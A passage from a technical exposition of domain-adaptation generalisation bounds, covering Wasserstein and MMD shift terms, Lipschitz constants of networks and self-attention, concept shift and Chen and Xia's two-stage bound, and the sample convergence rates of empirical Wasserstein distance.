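R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + W1(P_S, P_T) + λ.

Recall that the ground cost here is the kernel distance and that the loss must have norm at most 1 in the RKHS. Write φ(x) for the representation of x in the RKHS, so that c(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, and ℓ(x) for the loss between h and g at x. Functions in an RKHS have the reproducing property, which means that ℓ(x) is the inner product ⟨ℓ, φ(x)⟩. Averaging over each domain and subtracting gives

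R_T(h, g) − R_S(h, g) = ⟨ℓ, E_T[φ] − E_S[φ]⟩
 ≤ ‖ℓ‖ · ‖E_T[φ] − E_S[φ]‖
 ≤ ‖E_T[φ] − E_S[φ]‖.

The second line is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the third uses the assumption on the norm. Now take any coupling of the two distributions. The difference between the mean features is the mean of φ(X′) − φ(X), and the norm of a mean is at most the mean of the norms, so

‖E_T[φ] − E_S[φ]‖ ≤ E‖φ(X′) − φ(X)‖.

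The cheapest coupling makes the right-hand side equal to W1, and the template supplies λ as before.

The norm ‖E_T[φ] − E_S[φ]‖ is the MMD, so stopping the proof there gives the bound R_S(h) + MMD + λ, which is never looser than the bound with W1. For example, with a Gaussian kernel (σ = 1), source points 0, 1 and 2, and target points 0.1, 1.1 and 2.1, the MMD is 0.049 and W1 under the kernel distance is 0.100. Replacing the MMD with W1 in the last step of the proof therefore roughly doubles the shift term. With target points 1, 2 and 6, the MMD and W1 are both 0.47, so the last step changes nothing. This W1 also lacks the main attraction of ordinary W1, which keeps growing as the distributions move apart, because the Gaussian kernel distance between two inputs never exceeds √2.

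Wan, Mu and Kaski (2026), in *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS*, object that Redko and colleagues assume ‖ℓ‖ is at most 1. For graph classification with a shared labelling function, the paper proves a version that includes the norm, R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ‖ℓ‖·W1. The norm acts as the Lipschitz constant, and it is large for a model whose output changes quickly with its input.

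The choice of loss causes a further difficulty. The absolute error |h(x) − g(x)| has a kink wherever h and g cross, but the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel contains only smooth functions. The squared error has no kink, but it violates the triangle inequality, which the steps with λ require. A rougher kernel such as exp(−|x − x′|) on the real line does allow kinks, so the theorem's assumptions can be met, but not with the most common combination of kernel and loss.

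Redko and colleagues also cover learning from several sources, where the learner minimises a weighted average of the source risks, with weights α_j that add up to 1. For every hypothesis, this average differs from the target risk by at most the sum of α_j(W1_j + λ_j), where W1_j and λ_j compare source j with the target. Applying this inequality to both the trained hypothesis and the best target hypothesis shows that, apart from sampling error, the trained hypothesis's target risk exceeds the best one's by at most twice that sum. If W1_j + λ_j is 0.05 for one source and 0.2 for another, the excess is at most 0.25 with equal weights and at most 0.1 with all the weight on the first. However, sampling error is smallest when the weights are proportional to the sample sizes, so putting all the weight on one source increases it.

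If a few target points have labels, the learner can weight the target risk by α and the source risk by 1 − α. The shift then contributes at most 2(1 − α)(W1 + λ), which is zero at α = 1. However, a large α makes the learner depend heavily on a few labels. When 1% of the labelled examples come from the target, the leading sampling term is ten times as large at α = 1 as at α = 0.01.

### Losses that jump

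Neither theorem covers the 0-1 loss, which is the loss people usually care about in classification. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, all the source mass is at −0.001, all the target mass is at 0.001, and the correct label is 0 at both points. W1 is only 0.002, but the error rate rises from 0 on the source to 1 on the target. Moving both points half as far from zero halves W1 without changing the error rates, so no fixed multiple of W1 can bound the increase. Redko and colleagues define their hypotheses as functions with values 0 and 1, but if the kernel is continuous and the input space is connected, their assumptions then allow only constant hypotheses.

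The usual remedy is a surrogate loss based on the margin. Let the model output a score s(x) and predict the sign of it, and let the label y be 1 or −1. The margin y·s(x) is positive when the prediction is correct. The surrogate is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, 0 when the margin is at least some threshold ρ, and linear in between. It is never below the 0-1 loss, and for a fixed label its Lipschitz constant is K/ρ, where K is the constant of the score. Hence

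target error rate ≤ source margin loss + (K/ρ)·W1,

where W1 now compares distributions of inputs together with their labels, and the ground cost forbids moving mass from one label to the other. With K = 1, ρ = 0.5 and W1 = 0.1, the shift adds at most 0.2 to the error rate. Doubling ρ halves this to 0.1, but the source loss then penalises correct predictions with margins up to 1 instead of 0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 10 does not help, because it multiplies K by 10 as well.

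Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is Lipschitz only if the predicted probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Chen and Xia give its constant as 1/a for probabilities between a and 1 − a. If a = 0.01 and the predicted probabilities are K-Lipschitz in x, the loss has constant 100K in x. With K = 0.5 and W1 = 0.2, the shift term is 10, which is more than the largest possible loss on this range, about 4.6.

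### The Lipschitz constant of a network

Shen and colleagues defend their assumption that hypotheses are K-Lipschitz by arguing that neural networks consist of Lipschitz parts and that regularisation keeps the weights small, so K "will not be too large". The fully connected networks in their experiments do consist of Lipschitz parts, but whether K stays small depends on how the Lipschitz constants of those parts combine.

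A linear layer stretches distances by at most its norm, the largest singular value of its weight matrix. Common activation functions, such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero) and tanh, have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts, so K is at most the product of the layer norms. This limit can grow quickly with depth. For ten layers of norm 1.5 it is about 58, which makes the shift term in the bound about 23 when W1 = 0.2.

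The true constant can be much smaller. For example, a network might have two linear layers with a ReLU between them, where the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second does the reverse. Each layer has norm 10, so the product is 100. But every coordinate is multiplied by 10 once and by 0.1 once, so the network never stretches a distance, and its constant is 1. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most.

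Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, estimate how much this misalignment matters. If the leading directions of successive layers are random and each layer stretches one direction far more than the rest, each activation layer lowers the constant by a factor of about π in high dimensions. For five linear layers with four activations between them, the product would be too large by a factor of nearly 100. This is the largest improvement one could hope for, because the directions in a trained network are not independent. Their method, SeqLip, checks the alignment of each neighbouring pair of layers and gave significantly lower estimates in their experiments.

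One cannot expect to compute K exactly either. A ReLU network is linear in each region where the same units are active, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among the matrices for these regions. With 20 hidden units there are up to about a million patterns of active units, and each further unit doubles this maximum. Scaman and Virmaux prove that deciding whether the constant of a two-layer ReLU network is below a given value is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for all such networks unless P = NP. The largest gradient norm over a sample of inputs is easy to compute, but it is only a lower bound on K, and bounding the risk requires an upper bound.

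For transformers, the networks behind current language models, there may be no finite constant. Their central operation is self-attention, which replaces the vector of each token in a sequence with a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights come from dot products between token vectors, through the softmax function. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this operation is not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs. In the simplest case each of N tokens is a single number, and the output for token i is

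Σ_j P_ij x_j, with P_ij proportional to exp(a·x_i·x_j).

If x_i is 0, all the weights are 1/N and the output is the mean of the tokens. The derivative of the output with respect to x_i is aV + 1/N, where V is the variance of the tokens. With a = 1, the derivative is about 6.3 for the tokens 0, 3 and −3, and about 600 for 0, 30 and −30. The derivative is unbounded because the variance can be arbitrarily large.

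Restricting the inputs to a bounded region makes the constant finite, but its value depends on the region. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the known limits for self-attention grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs. In a bound on target risk, the region must also contain the target inputs, which may be larger or longer than any in the source. Kim and colleagues propose a variant that computes the weights from squared distances instead of dot products and uses the same matrix for queries and keys (the two projections of the tokens that attention compares). This variant is Lipschitz on all inputs, but their upper bound on its constant still grows like √N·log N in the Euclidean norm.

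### Rescaling the features

Chen and Xia consider the constants of large networks such as ResNet-50 and transformers still hard to analyse. They therefore measure W1 between representations, so that K describes only the final layer. If that layer is linear, its constant is easy to compute, but the two factors in the shift term then depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

Multiplying every feature by a positive number a, and adjusting the final layer to keep the predictions the same, multiplies W1 by a and divides K by a. The product of K and W1 does not change, and neither does λ if the same rescaling applies to the other hypotheses in the class. In the vacuous example, with K = 10 and W1 = 0.2, choosing a = 0.01 gives W1 = 0.002 and K = 1,000. The domains now look nearly identical, but the bound is still 4.07. Training that reduces the distance between representations, as in the method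 of Shen and colleagues, can therefore do so by shrinking the features, without improving the bound.

Rescaling features by different amounts can change the product K·W1. Suppose the final layer uses only the first of two features, with slope 1, and the target is the source moved by 0.1 in the first feature and 3 in the second. W1 is about 3 and K is 1, so 2K·W1 is about 6. Shrinking only the second feature by a factor of 100 lowers W1 to 0.104 and leaves K at 1, so the shift term falls to 0.21 with no change in any prediction. This tightens the overall bound as long as the second feature is irrelevant to the label. If it is relevant, a hypothesis that uses it now needs a slope 100 times as steep, and the limit on K may exclude that hypothesis from the class, which would raise λ.

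### Concave certificates

A single constant describes a model by its steepest slope anywhere, even if the slope is that steep only over a tiny distance or far from the data. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, replaces the constant with a curve. For each distance t, let Δ(t) be the largest amount by which the loss can rise when one of the source points moves by at most t, and let C be the lowest concave function that is nowhere below Δ. Then, for a source of finitely many points,

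R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + C(W1).

The proof uses the optimal coupling. A move of length t raises the loss by at most Δ(t), which is at most C(t), so the risk rises by at most the average of C over all the moves. Since C is concave and the average length of the moves is W1, Jensen's inequality implies that this average is at most C(W1). If the loss is L-Lipschitz, Δ(t) is at most L·t. Because L·t is concave, C(t) is also at most L·t, so the new bound is never looser than L·W1.

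The concave bound can be much tighter than K·W1. Let h(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−40x)), a sigmoid with Lipschitz constant K = 10. Half the source lies at −0.3 with label 0 and half at 0.3 with label 1, and each point keeps its label as it moves. The absolute error is nearly zero at both points. If a point moves towards zero, its loss stays small for most of the way and then climbs steeply. The concave curve over this loss profile is a straight line with slope 2.55 up to a distance of about 0.37. At W1 = 0.2 the risk can therefore rise by at most 0.51, whereas K·W1 is 2.

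Chu also proves a lower bound on the worst-case risk over all targets within a given distance, and in this example it equals the upper bound. The worst target leaves about 45% of the mass in place and moves the rest a distance of 0.365, across the boundary. A common alternative is to multiply W1 by the largest gradient at the source points, which gives a rise of only 0.00005 here. This approximates the effect of very small shifts and is not an upper bound.

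The curve also works for losses without a Lipschitz constant, including the 0-1 loss when no source point is too close to the decision boundary. If each correctly classified source point has to move at least r before its prediction changes, the error rate rises by at most W1/r. With r = 0.3 and W1 = 0.2, the increase is at most about 0.67. A single correctly classified source point very close to the boundary can make r so small that W1/r exceeds 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

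Chu shows that, for a linear model with unbounded inputs, the loss |error|^α has a finite worst case over a Wasserstein ball of order p only if α is at most p. The squared error therefore has a bound in terms of W2 but not W1. However small the W1 ball, a distribution within it can have an arbitrarily large expected squared error, because a small enough probability mass can move arbitrarily far.

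For a deep network the exact curve is usually intractable, so Chu finds a concave curve for each layer and feeds the output of one into the next. This helps with layers whose output saturates. For example, a normalisation layer divides a vector x of n features by √(‖x‖²/n + c), where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With c = 0.00001 its Lipschitz constant is 316. But with n = 768, two inputs at distance 1 from each other have outputs at most 55 apart, because all outputs lie in a ball of radius √n. For linear layers and ReLU, the curve is a straight line whose slope is the Lipschitz constant. For a plain ReLU network, the method therefore gives the product of the layer norms again, which is as loose as before. Chu describes the result for such networks as free of dependence on depth, which is true only if the product stays bounded as layers are added.

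### Where the linear term is exact

A bound that uses only W1 and a Lipschitz constant cannot in general improve on a linear one. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, using a model with one parameter θ between 0 and 1 and the loss |1 − θx|. All the source mass is at x = 1, so ordinary training chooses θ = 1 and reaches a source risk of zero. The trained model's loss is |1 − x|, which has Lipschitz constant L = 1. Every coupling moves all the mass from x = 1 to the target inputs, so W1 is the average of |1 − x| over the target. This average is also the target risk, so R_T = R_S + L·W1 for every target distribution.

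The factor 2K in the bound of Shen and colleagues also cannot be reduced in general. Let all the source mass be at 0 and all the target mass at 0.2, let h(x) = 0.5 + 0.5x, and let the common labelling function be f(x) = 0.5 − 0.5x, which belongs to the class. Then K = 0.5, λ = 0 and the source risk is 0. At the target, h is 0.6 and f is 0.4, so the target risk is 0.2, which equals 2K·W1.

In both examples, all the mass moves in a direction in which the loss rises at its maximum rate. If the loss is linear with slope L over the relevant region and the whole source distribution moves by a fixed distance, the risk rises by L·W1 for a move in the direction of steepest increase, falls by L·W1 for a move in the opposite direction, and stays the same for a move at right angles. W1 is the same in all three cases, so a tighter bound needs information about the direction of the shift.

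## When the relation between inputs and labels also changes

W1 between the input distributions does not depend on the labels. Suppose half the source inputs are at 0 with label 0, and the other half are at 1 with label 1. The target has the same inputs with the labels swapped. W1 is zero because the input distributions are identical. The hypothesis h(x) = x, which has K = 1, is right on every source example and wrong on every target example, so R_S(h) = 0 and R_T(h) = 1.

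The bound R_S(h) + 2K·W1 + λ holds in this example only because of λ. At each input the correct label is 0 in one domain and 1 in the other, so any hypothesis errs by h(x) in one and by 1 − h(x) in the other. Its two risks therefore sum to 1, which makes λ equal to 1. The bound is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which is correct but vacuous because the risk can never exceed 1.

A representation can create swapped labels where the original problem had none. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with source inputs uniform between −1 and 0 and target inputs uniform between 1 and 2. The source label is 1 above −0.5, and the target label is 1 below 1.5. A classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either domain, so λ is 0 if the class contains it. A representation that adds 1 to every source input and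 subtracts 1 from every target input makes both domains uniform between 0 and 1, so W1 falls from 2 to 0. But the label is now 1 on the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target, so λ rises from 0 to 1.

Source data and unlabelled target inputs cannot show this rise in λ. In the two-point example, these data are the same whether the target labels match the source labels or reverse them, but λ is 0 in the first case (if the hypothesis class contains h(x) = x) and 1 in the second. For any hypothesis, the target risks in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more.

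Knowing how often each label occurs in the target does not help either. *To transfer or not transfer* (Zhan and Zeng, 2023) replaces λ with the W1 distance between the two label distributions. The two-point example contradicts the resulting bound. Half the labels are 1 in both domains, so the label distance and the bound are both 0, but the true target risk is 1.

### The gap between the labelling functions

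Zhao and colleagues replace λ with a term that describes the change in labels directly. If the labelling functions f_S and f_T take values between 0 and 1 and the loss is the absolute error, their bound is

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D(P_S, P_T) + min(E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|).

D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any set of the form |h(x) − h′(x)| > t, where h and h′ belong to the class and t lies between 0 and 1. The proof needs one change of domain and one triangle inequality:

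R_T(h) = R_T(h, f_T)
 ≤ R_S(h, f_T) + D(P_S, P_T)
 ≤ R_S(h) + E_S|f_S − f_T| + D(P_S, P_T).

Taking the two steps in the opposite order gives the same bound with E_T|f_S − f_T| in place of E_S|f_S − f_T|, so the bound holds with the smaller of the two.

The gap is zero under covariate shift, but λ can be positive if the hypothesis class is too simple. If the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, the gap never exceeds λ, because |f_S − f_T| ≤ |f_S − g| + |g − f_T| for every hypothesis g. The gap is 0.1 for two users who receive the same mail and disagree about a tenth of it, and 1 in the two-point example.

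The second line of the proof applies D to the disagreement between h and f_T, so it requires f_T to belong to the class. Zhao and colleagues state the theorem too generally, for any class. It fails, for example, when the class contains only the constants 0 and 1, the source mass is all at a point with label 0, the target mass is all at a point with label 1, and both domains share one labelling function. D is zero because each hypothesis takes the same value at both points, and the gap is zero because the labelling function is shared. The constant 0 has source risk 0, so the stated bound on its target risk is 0, but its target risk is 1.

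With W1 in place of D, the corresponding condition is that f_T has a finite Lipschitz constant K_f. As with a shared labelling function, the factor 2K becomes K + K_f:

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + (K + K_f)·W1(P_S, P_T) + E_S|f_S − f_T|.

With TV as the divergence, f_T needs no such condition, because TV covers every function between 0 and 1. This version predates the paper by Zhao and colleagues, and *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents it, citing Ben-David and colleagues. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) extend it to bounded losses and to labels that are random given the input in *On Deep Domain Adaptation*. They also warn that a mapping that brings the domains closer can widen the gap between their labels, as the representation in Zhao and colleagues' example does.

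### Domains that do not overlap

The gap E_T|f_S − f_T| depends on the value of f_S at target inputs, where the source may have no inputs. Chen and Xia object that the gap is then undefined. In the example of Zhao and colleagues, before the representation is applied, no source input lies between 1 and 2. Zhao and colleagues extend f_S by its threshold rule, which gives label 1 to the whole target and a gap of 0.5. One could also extend f_S to agree with f_T between 1 and 2, for a gap of 0, or to disagree with it everywhere in that interval, for a gap of 1. All three extensions describe the source domain equally well.

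Chen and Xia's general argument is that a conditional probability given x is unique only up to sets of inputs with probability zero. If a region has target mass but no source mass, one can set f_S to any constant there, which alters E_T|f_S − f_T| but no source probability. Source data cannot determine f_S in the region, because no source example falls there. The same holds for E_S|f_S − f_T| with the domains exchanged. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes incomplete overlap, where the source does not cover the target, as typical of many high-dimensional problems.

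The objection is stronger against estimating the gap than against the bound. The bound holds for every extension that meets its assumptions, so one may choose the extension that makes it smallest. With W1, though, an extension that follows the other domain's labels closely may have to be steep, which raises K_f. With TV, the bound is vacuous for every extension if the domains don't overlap at all, because their divergence is then 1.

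### Moving inputs and labels together

One way to avoid the problem is to treat each labelled example (x, y) as a single point and transport the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Suppose the loss changes by at most L_o per unit change in the hypothesis's output and by at most L_y per unit change in the label. For the absolute error, both constants are 1. If h is K-Lipschitz, then

|ℓ(h(x′), y′) − ℓ(h(x), y)| ≤ K·L_o·c(x, x′) + L_y·|y − y′|.

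Take the right-hand side as the ground cost between labelled examples, and let W_joint be the W1 distance that it defines. The coupling argument behind the earlier W1 bounds then gives

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + W_joint.

This bound has no λ or labelling functions, and it allows labels to be random. In the two-point example with K = 1, changing a label in place and moving an input across to the matching label are both moves of distance 1, so W_joint is 1 and the bound is exact. With K = 0.5, moving the input is a move of distance only 0.5, so W_joint is 0.5. The hypothesis h(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x has source risk 0.25 and target risk 0.75, so the bound, 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, is again exact.

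If only the class frequencies change, W_joint can give a loose bound. Suppose a classifier has a risk of 0.02 on class 0 and 0.1 on class 1, and class 1 grows from 50% to 70% of the data while the inputs within each class stay the same. The risk rises from 0.06 to 0.076. But any coupling has to change the label of at least 20% of the mass, so under the absolute error the joint bound is at least 0.06 + 0.2 = 0.26.

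Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, compare the domains class by class instead. Let π_S(k) and π_T(k) be the frequencies of class k, R_S,k(h) the source risk on that class, and W1_k the distance between the source and target inputs in it. Then

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + Σ_k |π_T(k) − π_S(k)|·R_S,k(h) + L·Σ_k π_T(k)·W1_k.

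In the example, the distances W1_k are zero and the frequency term is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.024, so the bound is 0.084. A change in class frequencies does little harm here because the classifier is accurate on both classes.

### Chen and Xia's bound

W_joint is a single number, so it does not show how much of the shift comes from the inputs and how much from the labels. Chen and Xia separate the two by choosing the coupling in two stages. The first stage couples the inputs alone, using entropic optimal transport:

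W_β(P_S, P_T) = min over couplings γ of ( E_γ[c(X, X′)] + β·KL(γ‖P_S⊗P_T) ).

Here P_S⊗P_T is the coupling that draws X and X′ independently. The second term penalises departures of γ from independence, and β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. When β = 0, W_β equals W1. The coupling γ* attains the minimum.

A positive β guarantees that there is only one such coupling. The transport cost is linear in γ and the KL penalty is strictly convex, so if two different couplings attained the minimum, their average would have a value below it. Without the penalty, several couplings can tie, and they can differ in how often they pair points with different labels. For example, moving the points 0, 1 and 2 onto 1, 2 and 6 costs the same whether every point moves to the next target in order or only the point at 0 moves, to 6. If the source labels are 0, 1 and 1 and the target labels are 1, 1 and 0, the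 first plan mismatches two of the three pairs and the second mismatches none. With β > 0, γ* is a particular mixture of plans, with a mismatch rate between these extremes.

The second stage compares the labels of coupled inputs. Chen and Xia define concept shift as

S = E_γ*[ W1( P_S(y|X), P_T(y|X′) ) ],

the expected distance between the label distribution at a source input and the label distribution at the target input coupled to it. If the labels are deterministic, this is the average of |f_S(X) − f_T(X′)|. The definition only ever evaluates f_S at source inputs and f_T at target inputs, so it needs no extension. Changing either function on a set of inputs that has probability zero in its own domain leaves S unchanged, because γ* gives that set no mass either.

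The proof of the bound glues the two stages together. Draw a pair (X, X′) from γ*, then draw labels (Y, Y′) from the cheapest coupling of P_S(y|X) and P_T(y|X′). Whatever X′ is, Y has distribution P_S(y|X), so (X, Y) has exactly the source's joint distribution. By the same reasoning, (X′, Y′) has the target's. The four variables therefore form a coupling of the two joint distributions, and the inequality for the loss gives

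R_T(h) − R_S(h) = E[ℓ(h(X′), Y′) − ℓ(h(X), Y)]
 ≤ K·L_o·E[c(X, X′)] + L_y·E|Y − Y′|.

The expected label distance E|Y − Y′| is S by construction. The expected input distance E[c(X, X′)] is at most W_β, because W_β adds a penalty that is never negative. Hence

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + K·L_o·W_β(P_S, P_T) + L_y·S.

The two Lipschitz factors can differ greatly. For cross-entropy with predicted probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, L_o is 100, while L_y is 4.6 by Chen and Xia's formula, ln((1 − a)/a) with a = 0.01. In this case, a unit of concept shift adds much less to the bound than a unit of input shift, unless K is small.

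The glued coupling is one of those over which W_joint takes its minimum, so the joint bound is never looser than Chen and Xia's. Theirs is in turn never looser than the W1 bound with a gap between labelling functions, at least for the absolute error and β = 0. By the triangle inequality,

E_γ*|f_S(X) − f_T(X′)| ≤ E_S|f_S − f_T| + K_f·W1,

and adding K·W1 to both sides gives the two shift terms. This holds for every extension of f_T to the source inputs, including the most favourable one.

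### Four labelled points per domain

A small example shows how the bounds compare. Each domain has four equally likely inputs on the real line, and the target inputs lie 0.2 to the right of the source inputs:

| Source input | Source label | Target input | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.2 | 1 |

The labels of the last two points have been swapped. Let h rise from 0 to 1 between the inputs 0 and 1, stay at 1 until 9, and fall back to 0 at 10. Then h has K = 1 and a source risk of 0. Its absolute errors on the target are 0.2, 0, 0.8 and 1, so its target risk is 0.5.

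With β = 0, the only optimal coupling moves each input 0.2 to the right, so W1 is 0.2. Two of the four coupled pairs have different labels, so S is 0.5, and Chen and Xia's bound is 0 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The joint bound is lower because its coupling can move the input at 9 to 10.2 and the one at 10 to 9.2, which keeps their labels. These two moves add 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 to the sum, whereas moving both inputs 0.2 and changing both labels would add 2.4. W_joint is therefore (0.2 + 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.8)/4 = 0.6.

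| Bound (true target risk 0.5) | Value | What it needs to know about target labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2K·W1 + λ | 0.85 | the target risks of the hypotheses in the class, to find the best joint one |
| W1 with a gap between labelling functions | 0.825 at best | both labelling functions at the same inputs |
| Chen and Xia, β = 0 | 0.7 | labels at the target inputs |
| W_joint | 0.6 | labels at the target inputs |
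| Class by class (Yeom and colleagues) | 0.6 | class frequencies, and the target inputs in each class |

In the first row, the best 1-Lipschitz hypothesis has a joint error λ of 0.45, mostly because it cannot change fast enough between 9 and 9.2 or between 10 and 10.2. The second row uses the extension of f_T with K_f = 1.25, which gives a gap of 0.375.

The entropy penalty makes Chen and Xia's bound looser. With β = 0.2, the value they use in their experiments, γ* sends about 1.8% of the mass to the other target in the same pair of neighbours. The average distance rises only from 0.2 to 0.214, but the penalty adds 0.259, so W_β is 0.474. S is still 0.5 because the extra mismatches in the first pair offset the extra matches in the second. The bound becomes 0.974, which is almost vacuous. The proof also works without the penalty, so replacing W_β with the average distance under γ* gives a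 valid bound of 0.714.

For the same reason, W_β stays positive when the two domains are identical. Only the coupling that leaves every input in place has zero transport cost, and only the independent coupling has zero penalty. These couplings differ unless all the mass sits at one point. Comparing the four source points with themselves at β = 0.2 gives W_β = 0.276. S is also slightly positive (0.007) because γ* couples a few neighbours that have different labels. The bound therefore allows the risk to rise by 0.283 even though the domains are identical. Chen and Xia recommend a small but positive β, and their default of 0.01 lowers W_β in this comparison to about 0.014.

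Chen and Xia describe their bound as estimable, unlike those with λ, and provide an estimator for each of the two shifts. The estimator for concept shift uses labelled examples from the target, but averaging the loss over those examples also estimates the target risk directly. For a fixed hypothesis and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 1,000 such examples give the risk to within 0.043 with 95% confidence, without a Lipschitz constant. The bound is more useful for diagnosis, since it separates a possible rise in risk due to the inputs from one due to the labels, and the same two shift terms apply to every K-Lipschitz hypothesis.

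### Adaptation without target labels

Without target labels, the learner has to assume something about how the domains are related. The most common assumption is covariate shift, which rules out swapped labels. But Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that covariate shift does not remove the need for other assumptions, such as a small distance between the input distributions or a hypothesis with low error on both domains. They also show that weighting source examples to match the target inputs is unreliable, because it can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another when the learner cannot distinguish the two tasks using its training data.

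Stronger assumptions may still not be enough. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner assume that the domains are closely related and that a small class contains a perfect hypothesis for the target. Even then, the total number of examples the learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

For example, suppose there are N possible emails, a random half of them are spam, and the source draws uniformly from all N. The target user receives either only spam or only legitimate mail, drawn uniformly from the relevant half. Each email has the same label in both domains. The hypothesis class contains only "always spam" and "never spam", so one of the two is perfect for this user. To find out which one, the learner needs a target email that also appears in the labelled source sample. With s source examples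 and t target examples, the expected number of matching pairs is st/N. If N is a trillion, a million examples from each domain give one match on average.

A more encouraging result of Ben-David and Urner identifies settings where unlabelled target data provably help, because they can make up most of the large sample, while the labelled source sample need only be about as large as in ordinary learning. The data might then be, for example, a thousand labelled source emails and a billion unlabelled target emails.

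The W1 bounds do not require inputs to coincide exactly, because they assume that nearby inputs have similar labels, which makes a labelled neighbour informative. In the email example the labels are random, so a neighbour's label is uninformative. Checking whether the labels in a real target vary smoothly, and whether they follow the same rule as in the source, again requires information about target labels. A single labelled target email would be enough to choose the right hypothesis in the email example.

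## How far samples misstate the distance

P_S and P_T are not known exactly, so W1 has to be estimated from samples, which need no labels. The usual estimate is the plug-in estimator, W1(P̂_S, P̂_T), where the empirical measures P̂_S and P̂_T each put equal mass on every point of a sample.

With continuous data, the plug-in estimate is almost always positive even when the two domains are identical, because two samples practically never coincide and so some mass has to move. Suppose both domains are uniform between 0 and 1, the source sample is 0.2 and 0.7, and the target sample is 0.4 and 0.9. Pairing the points in order moves each by 0.2, so the estimate is 0.2, although the true distance is 0.

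Sampling error biases the plug-in estimate upward, so its average is never below the true distance. Let f be a 1-Lipschitz function that attains W1(P_S, P_T). The difference between the two sample means of f equals W1(P_S, P_T) on average. The plug-in estimate is the largest such difference over all 1-Lipschitz functions, so it is at least as large as the difference for f.

How far above it can be depends on e_n, the average W1 between a distribution and a sample of n points from it. By the triangle inequality, the average plug-in estimate exceeds the true distance by at most e_n for the source plus e_n for the target. If the domains are identical and the samples have equal size, the average lies between e_n and 2e_n. (The lower limit follows from the argument with f, applied with one sample held fixed.)

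### Wrong proportions and empty space

A sample differs from its distribution partly because the wrong proportion of its points falls in each place. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) gives the example of a distribution with probability 1/2 on each of two points a distance of 1 apart. If a fraction Z of a sample of size n falls on the first point, the W1 distance between the sample and the distribution is |Z − 1/2|, which averages about 0.4/√n in any dimension.

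In one dimension, the error comes entirely from wrong proportions in the sample. W1 is the area between the true cumulative distribution F and the sample's. At each x, the sample's value has standard deviation √(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n). Integrating this for the uniform distribution on [0, 1] gives e_n ≤ 0.393/√n, so 100 points give an average error below 0.04.

In higher dimensions the empty space between sample points matters more. Consider the uniform distribution on the unit cube in d dimensions, with the maximum norm as ground cost, so that the distance between two inputs is their largest coordinate difference. The inputs within r of a given sample point fill at most a small cube of side 2r. The n small cubes have a total volume of at most n(2r)^d, so a fresh input is further than r from every sample point with probability at least 1 − n(2r)^d. The average distance to the nearest sample point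 is the integral of this probability over r. Integrating the lower limit from 0 to n^(-1/d)/2, where it reaches zero, gives

e_n ≥ ½ · d/(d + 1) · n^(-1/d).

Under any coupling, every unit of mass has to travel at least as far as the nearest sample point. The calculation doesn't depend on the points being random, so the lower bound applies to any n points with any weights. Weed and Bach (2017) recount in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* that Richard Dudley proved in the late 1960s that a lower bound of order n^(-1/d) holds for every distribution with a density, with a constant that depends on the distribution.

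### One scale at a time

For a distribution on a bounded region, e_n is at most a constant times

- n^(-1/2) for d = 1,
- n^(-1/2) · log n for d = 2,
- n^(-1/d) for d above 2.

The proof constructs a transport plan that corrects the sample at successively finer scales. It divides the unit cube into 2^d cells of side 1/2, each of those into 2^d cells of side 1/4, and so on, so that level ℓ has 2^(dℓ) cells of side 2^(-ℓ). The plan first moves mass between the level-1 cells until each holds the right amount, then between the level-2 cells inside each level-1 cell, and so on down the levels.

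At level ℓ, mass moves only within a cell of the level above, so it travels at most 2^(-(ℓ-1)). The amount that moves is at most the sum, over all cells of the level, of the difference between the cell's probability and its share of the sample. For a cell with probability p this difference averages at most √(p/n), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum over 2^(dℓ) cells is at most √(2^(dℓ)/n). Level ℓ therefore costs at most

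2^(-(ℓ-1)) · √(2^(dℓ)/n) = (2/√n) · 2^(ℓ(d/2 − 1)).

If we stop after k levels, the remaining mass only has to move within cells of side 2^(-k), which adds at most 2^(-k) to the bound.

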